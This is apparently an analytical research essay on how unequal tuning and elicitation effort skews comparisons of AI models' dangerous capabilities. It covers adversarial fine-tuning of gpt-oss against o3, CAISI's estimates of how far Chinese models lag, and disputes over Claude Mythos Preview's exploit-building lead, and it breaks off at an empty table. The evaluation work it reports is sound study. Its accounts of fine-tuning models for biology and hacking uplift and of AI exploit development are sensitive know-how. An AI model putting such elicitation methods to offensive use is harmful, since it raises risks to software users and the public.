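The middle inequality was measured, and the others follow from the assumption. The reference model won with the smaller tuning budget, so it would also win at equal effort, as in Dodge and colleagues' rule.

For this decision, the unequal comparison is better evidence than an equal one would have been. If OpenAI had compared o3 with an untouched gpt-oss, the result would not have shown whether an attacker could close the gap by fine-tuning. The unequal test addresses that question. It also reflects what attackers can do, because they can fine-tune gpt-oss as they like but don't have o3's parameters.

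It also takes less work, because the tester doesn't have to tune every reference model with the same care. Wallace and colleagues didn't have the capacity to fine-tune every comparison model. They expected most differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss, so when another model beat it, they were more confident that the other model really was more capable.

The other open-weight models need a slightly different argument because gpt-oss didn't trail them. Fine-tuning them too could only have raised their best scores, so under the same assumption the measured lead is an upper limit:

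S_N(e) − S_R(e) ≤ S_N(e_N) − S_R(e_R)

On the outside biology tests, fine-tuned gpt-oss was about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528, even when DeepSeek could browse the web. Its lead would probably have been smaller if both models had received equal tuning effort. Wallace and colleagues also ran a more equal comparison, using the released gpt-oss without web browsing. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well or better. However, gpt-oss was significantly ahead on one of OpenAI's tests even without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning doesn't explain its clear lead there.

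### Limits of deliberately unequal effort

The argument covers only the effort that OpenAI made. A later attacker with better data or scaffolds could get more out of gpt-oss, and the inequality doesn't rule out that such a model would surpass o3. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their scaffolds simple. They also tried several other ways to raise the cybersecurity score, and none added more than four points. This makes a large improvement with the techniques of 2025 less likely, but people can keep applying new techniques to a downloaded model for years. A tester would therefore want gpt-oss to trail o3 by a comfortable margin, but the two were about level on the outside biology tests.

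Extra effort also doesn't always help. Fine-tuning can damage a model, and a large effort done badly may achieve less than a small one done well. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's fine-tuning produced no clear improvement. Wallace and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's general weaknesses in long tasks, such as poor time management, and partly to its extensive earlier training. Their explanation is plausible, but a less effective fine-tuning method could have given the same result. Testers can reduce the problem by using the better of the tuned and untuned scores for each test.

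The open-weight comparison covered only biology. In cybersecurity, o3 was the only reference model, so those tests don't show how much hacking ability gpt-oss added to what people could already download.

Unequal tuning effort strengthens a conclusion only when it biases the comparison against that conclusion. The same scores would be poor evidence that gpt-oss is a better model than DeepSeek's, since only gpt-oss was fine-tuned. They are also of little use for judging how dangerous a fine-tuned DeepSeek model could be, and Wallace and colleagues say the scores underestimate the worst case for the other open-weight models. A developer that claims its new model is far ahead of the others, as Anthropic did when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, can best support the claim by putting the extra effort into the older models. But doing so also makes a dangerous lead easier to miss, so the test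 that best supports the claim isn't always the safest one to base a decision on.

The reference model may itself be a poor standard. If the tests that placed o3 below the High level missed a dangerous skill, a lower score for gpt-oss on the same tests wouldn't show that gpt-oss lacks that skill. Comparing each release with the previous one can also let the total risk grow. If ten open-weight releases in a row each beat the best existing model by 3 points, each step looks small, but the tenth release is 30 points above the starting point. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to also consider absolute risk. The EU test has some protection, because a reference model must predate the Code or have completed a full risk assessment.

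## How much of the measured lag of Chinese models could be unequal effort?

In its own tests, the Chinese company DeepSeek found that its V4 Pro model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested V4 in April 2026 and found that it performed only about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old (CAISI, 2026).

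The eight-month capability lag means that the leading models reached V4's score eight months before V4 did. Anyone can download V4 and remove its safeguards. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. If testers brought out less of V4's ability than of its rivals', defenders have less time to prepare than the measured lag implies.

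### What CAISI held equal

CAISI committed to its suite of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which V4 did well. It tested V4 on nine, covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Models work as agents on three of them: SWE-bench Verified; CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking puzzles; and PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, in which a model rewrites command-line programs in a different programming language.

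For these three, CAISI ran every model in the same simple ReAct scaffold with the same token budget. It counted tokens by a formula given in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026):

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

The token cap gives full weight to text that the model writes and very little to text that it rereads at every step. Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens and reads 300,000 different ones, but rereads its record so often that its total input is 10 million. Its weighted total is 200,000 + 69,000 + 200,000 = 469,000 tokens, just under the cap of 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. The cap for the other two tests was 1 million.

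CAISI also took precautions against bad hosting. Epoch AI found that the companies that host open models are the biggest source of error in test scores, especially for new models. Some cut answers short or returned nothing. CAISI ran V4 on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and maximum reasoning, then checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. This makes a serious hosting fault unlikely, but it doesn't show that V4 used the scaffold's tools well over a long run, since GPQA-Diamond involves no tools.

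### What CAISI didn't hold equal

CAISI didn't search for the scaffold that suited each model best. It acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompt, scaffold and token budget.

The choice of scaffold could explain part of the gap in an earlier CAISI test. In late 2025, CAISI measured 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 63.0% for GPT-5. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi's by up to 15. According to the news site The Decoder, Epoch's scores for the two models ranged from about 55% to 72%, which puts CAISI's score for Kimi near the bottom. If CAISI's scaffold was the worst choice for both models, switching to the best one would cut GPT-5's 6.8-point lead by 4 points.

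Epoch AI still considers a standard scaffold good enough for most comparisons between models. Customising it for each model risks fitting it to the test and makes the results harder to compare. To find out what the best models can do, Epoch AI advises using the developers' own products. A lag estimate needs both a standard scaffold and the developers' products, because it compares models to establish what they can do.

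CAISI did adapt its prompt in at least one case. When it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in July 2026, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for the mathematics tests. The prompt asks for an explanation, an exact final answer and a confidence score. Without it, GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower. The scores for V4 and GPT-5.5 match the ones CAISI published in May, so it probably didn't rerun those models with Z.ai's prompt. A tester who used a single prompt for every model would have made GLM-5.2 look worse at mathematics than it is.

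The equal token cap could also have favoured the Chinese models. In AISI's earlier hacking tests, newer, stronger models gained most from large token budgets, so a low cap may hide part of the American lead. CAISI removed another possible handicap in the GLM-5.2 tests by switching off the American models' outer layer of safeguards, which can block answers.

### How CAISI turns task results into one score

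CAISI combines the results with a method borrowed from exam research, item response theory. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The log-odds that a model succeeds at a task equal the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, θᵢ − δⱼ. A model whose ability equals the difficulty therefore succeeds half the time, and a given increase in ability raises the log-odds by the same amount on every task. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then puts ability on a scale where a 200-point increase triples the odds of success, so one unit of log-odds is about 182 points (200 divided by ln 3).

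| Model | Score | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | ± 28 |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 | ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | ± 46 |

GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 multiplies its odds of success by about 12.5. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

A single score can't show that a model is good at mathematics and bad at hacking, as V4 roughly is. The statistical assumptions behind the score may also not fully hold. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data that standard estimation methods assume. CAISI fitted its scale to 35 models, while an exam board may have thousands of candidates.

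### Converting a biased score into months

CAISI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much unequal effort could change the lag. If 460 points correspond to about eight months of progress, the frontier moved roughly 57 points a month. CAISI doesn't publish this rate, and two models are too few to estimate it precisely, so the results below are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

A bias that lowers a model's success rate from 60% to 50% lowers its log-odds by 0.41, which is equivalent to about 74 points, or 1.3 months of lag. The table shows the same conversion for three effects from earlier tests of finished models. Its last column assumes that the bias affects only the three agent benchmarks.

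| Change in success rate | What caused it | Points | Months, if every task is affected | Months, if only agent benchmarks are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 60% | Invented example | 74 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 45.9% → 55.4% | Claude Code instead of a standard scaffold, on SWE-bench Pro | 69 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 42% → 78% | Claude Code instead of CORE-Agent, on CORE-Bench | 289 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 5% → 30% | 50 million tokens instead of 2 million, in AISI's example | 382 | 6.7 | 3.2 |

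The second row uses the highest reported score for that scaffold. With Augment Code's measurement of 49.8% instead, the effect is only half a month.

All these figures hold only if the bias affects just one model. If a better scaffold would have raised V4 and GPT-5.5 equally on the log-odds scale, the lag wouldn't change. The fourth column also depends on the bias shifting scores on every task by the same amount, which is unlikely, because a poor scaffold does no harm on a mathematics question that the model answers directly.

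A bias on one benchmark has a smaller effect on the overall score. CAISI weights the five subjects equally, and the benchmarks within each subject equally. But a test on which every model scores over 90% has little influence, because it hardly distinguishes between models of different ability. If we assume that the tasks within each benchmark are equally hard, the three agent benchmarks account for about half of the score's sensitivity to a shift in log-odds, and the three mathematics tests for about 4%. The last column is based on these shares. On similar assumptions, leaving out Z.ai's prompt would have increased GLM-5.2's measured lag by about half a month at most.

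Tasks within a benchmark aren't equally hard, though, and this makes the table's figures too low. Opus 4.6's biggest lead over V4 on any single benchmark is 63% to 46%, on the abstract reasoning test. That converts to 126 points, yet its overall lead is 199. GPT-5.5's lead on the hacking puzzles, 71% to 32%, converts to 300 points, yet its overall lead is 460. This is probably because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model, so even a large gain in ability changes the result on only some of them. A change in the average score therefore reflects a larger change in ability than the simple conversion gives, perhaps one and a half times as large or more. If the bias affects only the agent benchmarks, this roughly offsets the dilution, and a 10-point bias in scores on those tests would account for about a month of the lag or slightly more.

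The rate of 57 points a month is also questionable. Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5 and scored about 200 points more than V4, which CAISI considers similar to GPT-5. If Opus 4.6 was near the frontier, the leading models gained only about 33 points a month in those six months and about 100 a month in the next two and a half months. Correcting V4's score upward would move it through the slower period, when the leading models would have taken more than two months to gain 74 points. CAISI fits a straight trend line, which averages over these changes in pace.

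These conversions are rough, as figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index show. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by 8 points and four months on average. But it also reports that the frontier on the index rises by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months.

For unequal effort to explain the whole disagreement between DeepSeek and CAISI, V4 would have to gain 199 points to match Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 would have to gain nothing from the same care. On a task V4 now solves half the time, it would have to succeed 75% of the time. An ordinary mismatch between model and scaffold wouldn't explain a gap that large, but one as bad as CORE-Agent's with Opus 4.5 might, if it affected most of the tests. METR found that its own ReAct scaffold worked about as well as Claude Code for Opus 4.5, which suggests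 that simple scaffolds of this kind aren't bad in general, though V4 may respond differently than a Claude model.

Small gaps are much less secure. V4 leads GPT-5.4 mini by 51 points, but a bias of about 7 percentage points on typical tasks would reverse that. The lead is also within the margin of error for the difference between the two scores, which is about 54 points. Because of technical problems, GPT-5.4 mini has no score on the abstract reasoning test, so the two totals aren't based on the same set of benchmarks. CAISI sensibly calls the two models similar and uses them only to compare costs. A legal exemption that depends on whether one model scores higher than another would still require ranking them.

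### Tuning, benchmark choice or contamination?

DeepSeek and CAISI disagree mostly because they used different tests. Developers' own scores are usually accurate. When Epoch AI ran GPQA itself, most of its scores were close to the ones developers had reported. But DeepSeek can report its results correctly and still give a flattering picture by testing V4 on benchmarks where it does well.

The table shows CAISI's results for V4 and Opus 4.6, the two models that DeepSeek's data put about level.

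| Benchmark | Agent scaffold? | Questions public? | Opus 4.6 (%) | V4 (%) | V4's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | No | Yes | 92 | 97 | +5 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | No | Yes | 94 | 96 | +2 |
| FrontierScience | No | Yes | 72 | 74 | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | No | Yes | 95 | 96 | +1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | No | Yes | 91 | 90 | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | Yes | 79 | 74 | −5 |
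| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | Yes | 46 | 32 | −14 |
| PortBench | Yes | No | 60 | 44 | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No | Mostly not | 63 | 46 | −17 |

V4 is ahead on four benchmarks and far behind on three, none of which DeepSeek had reported. If the scaffold were the main problem, V4 should do badly on all the agent benchmarks and only on those. But its largest deficit is on ARC-AGI-2, which doesn't use the scaffold, and it is only 5 points behind on SWE-bench Verified, which does. Contamination fits better, since V4 does worst on the two tests with hidden questions. It doesn't explain the hacking puzzles, which come from a public platform. (CAISI estimated V4's score on those from a subset of the tasks, so that figure is less reliable.)

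The choice of benchmarks explains part of the pattern, even if the tests are sound. Both models score over 90% on the mathematics tests, so even a much better model couldn't lead by much. V4 will look level with Opus 4.6 on a suite of such tests, but a harder suite will separate them. The three causes probably overlap on PortBench, which is hard, hidden and dependent on the scaffold. Rerunning V4 on PortBench and changing only the scaffold, to one that suits it, would isolate the effect of tuning.

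CAISI's critics question its impartiality more than its benchmarks. In *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a Hacker News discussion started by enraged_camel, the commenter ollin notes that CAISI developed two of the benchmarks with the largest gaps. ollin leans towards thinking that DeepSeek tuned V4 for public benchmarks and that it is less capable on unfamiliar tasks. A less charitable reading is that a US agency ranked US models best on tests that only it can run. ollin adds that a tester can skew the result by overlooking more bugs when evaluating some models than others, and wouldn't be surprised if a Chinese-led evaluation reached the opposite conclusion.

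Unequal effort could bias CAISI's results because, as an American agency, it may know American models better and notice sooner when something goes wrong with them. Committing to the benchmarks in advance doesn't prevent this. But V4 trails by as much on ARC-AGI-2, which was made by an outside organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, as it does on CAISI's own tests. The possible bias is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the lag, though it does justify having someone else rerun PortBench.

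Z.ai's account of GLM-5.2 differs from CAISI's in much the same way. Z.ai rated the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%. It found the two models level in hacking. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old when GLM-5.2 came out.

### Why the Kimi K3 estimate is less certain

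Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, before making the parameters public. A week later, the American and British institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking ability. They found K3 well behind the leading American models and ahead of GLM-5.2 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They ran only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted, and its overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark, ExploitBench.

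ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each based on a recent security flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches across the tasks, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the final milestone, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

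The published confidence interval for K3 is wider than for other models because it was tested on fewer tasks. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that K3 is unusually weak or strong at browser attacks compared with other kinds of hacking. A single benchmark can be misleading. In CAISI's July scores, GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.8 by less than 3 points on ExploitBench (40.7% to 38.1%) but by 22 points on the hacking puzzles.

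Set-up also affects scores. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint assessment but 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, where the margin was 0.9 points. The joint assessment doesn't explain the change. The change is small compared with the gap between K3 and the leading models, but it is about a third of K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2.

The models ranked in the same order in a second test, a simulated attack on a company network. K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. All had up to 100 million tokens. If K3 needs more tokens than its rivals for the same work, this cap lowered its score more than theirs, but K3 did finish the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot has since released K3's parameters, according to TechInformed, so testers can now run the model on their own servers and use a full set of benchmarks.

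### Other estimates of the lag

Most estimates by other groups are shorter than eight months. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculated K3's lag on two indexes that combine many benchmarks. In the table, the low end of each K3 range comes from comparing K3 with the American models just above and below it, and the high end comes from trend lines.

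| Source | Model | Measure | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4 | Five subjects | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All subjects tested | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| UK AISI | V4 | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 on average |
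| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 6.1 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 2.9 |

The two estimates of K3's lag differ by about three months. K3 is good at agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch's index includes very hard mathematics, on which K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. The choice of index therefore changed K3's estimated lag by more than a 10-point tuning bias probably would. The K3 figure on Epoch's index is preliminary and relies partly on Moonshot's own results.

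The gap is smaller still in ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers. In the March 2026 ratings cited by Stanford HAI (2026), Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and DeepSeek's had 1,424. On the usual scale for such ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time. But votes on everyday questions are weak evidence of how models compare at hacking or long programming tasks.

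Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In late November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

UK AISI is the most open about unequal effort. It says its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. V4 also refused a few tasks, so the testers retried them. They did check whether the token cap was biasing the comparison. Their main comparison used 70 tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When they raised the cap to 50 million and used all 96 tasks, GLM-5.2 and V4 still matched the same closed models. For short hacking tasks, at least, a tight token budget doesn't explain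 the lag. UK AISI has no similar check for the scaffold.

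## Was Claude Mythos Preview as far ahead in cyber capability as it seemed?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding software flaws and turning them into exploits (working attacks). Anthropic argued that defenders therefore needed a head start before other people got a similar model. An immediate release could have helped attackers first if the lead was real. But if public models could already do the same with a little more care, the restriction gave defenders little extra time and kept a useful tool from most of them.

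Some of Anthropic's evidence came from giving several models the same test. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the older Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times when they reran the experiment. They also gave Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one run on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs, and graded the resulting crashes on a five-level scale. Opus and Sonnet each reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos reached level 5, full control of the program, on ten targets. Extra attempts can't explain the difference in this second test, because each model had the same number of runs.

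The headline discoveries are weaker evidence of a lead, because they don't compare Mythos with another model. Its best-known find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos found it in a search of about a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The result doesn't show whether an older model would have found the flaw in a thousand runs.

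### Recognising a flaw and finding one

Within days, AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix software flaws, argued that much of this didn't need a restricted model. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by its chief scientist Stanislav Fort, describes a test of eight small, cheap models on two flaws from Anthropic's announcement. All eight recognised the flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. Only one fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw, and another came close.

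These models had a much easier task than Mythos. Anthropic had given Mythos a whole program and asked it to concentrate on one file in each run. Fort showed each model only the function (a short section of code) that contained the flaw, and for OpenBSD the prompt also included a hint about what to check. Fort acknowledges that the scores are an upper bound on what the models could do unaided, but argues that a good scaffold would narrow the search in the same way.

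False alarms are a bigger problem. After a reader's challenge, Fort showed the models the FreeBSD function with the flaw fixed. Six models had three runs each, and they still reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. A scanner with that error rate would raise about 6,700 false alarms in a program with 10,000 sound functions. The rate on ordinary code may be lower, since a repaired function looks a lot like a broken one, but a model that calls most code vulnerable will flag real flaws too, whether or not it recognises them.

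Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested models without that help. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes giving five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole files that contained the two flaws. Each model had eight runs per file. In those 80 runs, the models named the right function as their main finding three times and never described either flaw completely.

The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the relevant function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all 16 runs. The OpenBSD flaw was still hard: Opus fully explained it in one run out of eight, and GPT-5.4 never did. Semgrep says no model found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints". That is too strong for the FreeBSD flaw, because seeing the function was enough.

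Semgrep's test was also unequal, because Semgrep put far less effort into the older models than Anthropic had put into Mythos. A model with a 5% chance of finding a flaw in any one run will fail all eight runs 66% of the time (0.95⁸), but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 runs. Semgrep didn't run Mythos either, so the experiment doesn't show how often Mythos would have passed. Semgrep later included Mythos in a larger benchmark, but the model was available only in Anthropic's own security scaffold, according to Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*. That comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the scaffold.

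AISLE responded to the complaint about isolated code with a scanner that goes through every file in a program. In *System Over Model*, Fort explains that a cheap model first writes a security briefing on each file, then looks for common kinds of flaw, then rechecks its findings several times. Across six models, the scanner found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the file that contained it, and wrongly reported it in only one of 18 runs on the repaired file.

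Both companies tested GPT-5.4 on that file. With Semgrep's simple prompt, it identified the flawed function in two of eight runs, and with Fort's scanner it found the flaw in all three. With so few runs, a split this favourable to the scanner would occur by chance about 6% of the time. AISLE also built the scanner after the flaw was public, which may have helped the scanner find it. Still, this is the most direct sign that better elicitation could get other models to do some of what seemed to require Mythos.

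Fort reports no similar success with the OpenBSD flaw. The scanner's results also needed human review. A scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel (the core of the system) left hundreds of possible flaws, and AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising by hand and with stronger AI tools. Some were real, unreported bugs. Running the models for the entire project, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100.

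### The wrong version of Mythos, and tests that were too easy

Other sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos on several cyber tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces part of the confusion to there being two versions of Mythos. Some testers had used an early checkpoint, a copy from before the model was finished, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger.

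The first results from AISI, the British institute, probably came from the early version of Mythos. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, but couldn't complete a second simulation. Epoch AI notes that the April version later completed the second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. With the same token limit, even the early version averaged 22 of 32 steps on the company network, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

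Using an early checkpoint makes Mythos's lead look smaller, as weak elicitation of Mythos would, but it isn't unequal tuning, and neither is testing an outdated model.

Scores on several benchmarks were also close to the ceiling, which is often below 100% because some tasks are faulty. For example, CyberGym asks models to reproduce about 1,500 known flaws, and Epoch AI found that around 5% of the descriptions were too vague. With both models near the ceiling, extra effort on either one would not have revealed a gap.

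Harder tests showed a large gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives results for ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws that developers have since fixed. Each model had two hours per task in the scaffold its developer recommends. Mythos built a working exploit from the intended flaw on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15, a gap of 2.5 on the log-odds scale. Moving Opus 4.5 from CORE-Agent to Claude Code, one of the largest scaffold effects measured, raised its CORE-Bench result by 1.6 on the same scale. Mythos and Opus 4.6 both ran in Claude Code, so a bad scaffold is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

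Anthropic ran both models itself, which leaves some doubt about how carefully it ran Opus. But on ExploitBench, where the models shared a scaffold, Mythos gained full control of the program on 21 of 41 tasks. Only one rival gained full control on any task. It did so on two, and only in a proprietary scaffold, so the extra effort went into the rival rather than Mythos.

### More flaws or more money?

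Companies reported far more software flaws after Anthropic gave them Mythos. Epoch AI counted CVEs, the entries in a public register of software flaws, for 21 organisations. High-severity and critical entries were 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

But the companies were also searching harder. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in usage credits, enough to pay for about 5,000 searches as expensive as the one on OpenBSD. Only the number of flaws found is public, not the amount spent on searching or the flaws found per dollar. A rise of 262% means 3.6 times as many flaws, which could mean that spending tripled and the flaws found per dollar rose by about a fifth, or that spending rose sixfold and the flaws found per dollar fell by 40%. Such a fall could happen even with a better model once it had found the easy flaws.

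The partners' own accounts don't separate the model's ability from the scale of its use either. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's cloud division said Mythos was better than earlier models. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, praised frontier models in general, including OpenAI's, and said these models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Both companies were using new models at a new scale, so an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

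### What the scans of curl show

The clearest evidence against a large lead in discovery comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg, reports that he expected a long list from Mythos but got five supposed vulnerabilities, of which only one was real, and it was minor. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws than earlier tools, and called the hype "primarily marketing".

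The tools had very different chances to find bugs, though. Over the previous eight to ten months, AISLE and two other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, so the easiest flaws were gone. Stenberg never had direct access to Mythos, and someone else ran a single scan and sent him the report.

| Date of search or release | Tool | Result in curl |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | AISLE | 29 valid findings, including 5 CVEs |
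| May 2026 | Mythos, one scan | 5 reported vulnerabilities, 1 confirmed |
| June 2026 release | AISLE, after the Mythos scan | 6 CVEs |
| August 2026 | Mythos | Nothing further to report |
| Late August 2026 | AISLE | 29 reports, including 6 CVEs |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's OSS Scanner, model not stated | 45 reported vulnerabilities, 5 confirmed |

AISLE responds to the point about earlier fixes by saying that it also found more vulnerabilities than Mythos when it searched second. The June release of curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most ever, and AISLE (2026) had found six of them since the Mythos scan. One was 25 years old. Mythos's low count therefore can't mean that curl had almost nothing left to find. AISLE's later findings also undermine Epoch AI's view, published before that release, that earlier tools seemed to have found everything in curl that Mythos otherwise would have.

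The August result is stronger because AISLE reported its findings after Stenberg had publicly announced that Mythos had no more to report. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, presents this as a six-to-zero win. The order of the searches favoured Mythos this time, and the curl maintainers, not AISLE, decided which reports deserved a CVE.

None of this equalises the effort behind each search. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, writes that several of the company's engineers spent a lot of time and energy on curl over about a year, which led to 35 CVEs, and credits the skilled people who backed up the tool's findings. AISLE uses a range of models, some of them Anthropic's, so the comparison is between a specialist team with its own software and the Mythos scans the curl project received. It shows that such a team can do better than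 those scans, but not that an older model is as capable as Mythos.

In November, less than three months after Mythos had "run out", Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 more reports. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and judged another 36 to be ordinary bugs. Anthropic doesn't say which model the service uses, so a newer one may have helped. The maintainers had also raised their bar for what counts as a vulnerability, so the five are hard to compare with earlier totals. Even so, the empty list in August was clearly not the limit of what Anthropic's tools could find in a fresh search.

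### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. The April version of Mythos was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). These figures measure distance from the trend, not the time rivals would need to catch up. Epoch AI took the scores from many sources, including the developers' own reports, so some unequal elicitation probably remains in the index.

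Epoch AI found no suitable benchmark for vulnerability discovery that was hard enough, and did not determine how large the advance was. It thinks Mythos's advantage in discovery may lie more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. The evidence from curl is mixed. Stenberg found barely any false positives among the roughly twenty bugs in the May report, but Mythos was wrong about four of the five it had called confirmed vulnerabilities.

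Unequal effort therefore explains much of the argument about discovery, because the competing results came from different amounts of code, help, money and staff time. It explains little of the argument about exploits, where the apparent tie with GPT-5.5 came mostly from an old checkpoint and easy tests.

Nearly everyone involved had a commercial interest. Anthropic gains customers from a reputation for having the most powerful model. AISLE, which Cohere acquired in November 2026, sells a competing service and argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. Semgrep's experiment supported filtering code before passing it to a language model, a result the company admits was "not unwelcome". Stenberg had no scanner to sell. The best-controlled exploit tests came partly from university researchers, though Anthropic ran its own models on those tests.

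Mythos's lead at low effort may matter more to the decision to restrict it than its lead at equal expert effort. AISLE's specialists could find flaws with public models, but most attackers don't have such a team. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. An attacker needs an exploit as well as a flaw, and the evidence for a large lead is strongest for exploits. It is less certain how much time the restriction gained. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

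## What would a fair comparison look like?

A fair comparison puts equal effort into tuning both models, but "equal effort" can mean using the same settings, running the same number of trials, spending the same amount, tuning each model to its best performance, or matching the effort a real user or attacker would make. These definitions can produce opposite rankings of the same two models.

Suppose model A solves 5% of a set of hacking tasks with a limit of 2 million tokens per attempt and 30% with a limit of 50 million, while model B solves 12% at those limits and any in between. Suppose also that A's tokens cost ten times as much as B's.

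| Meaning of equal effort | Set-up | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
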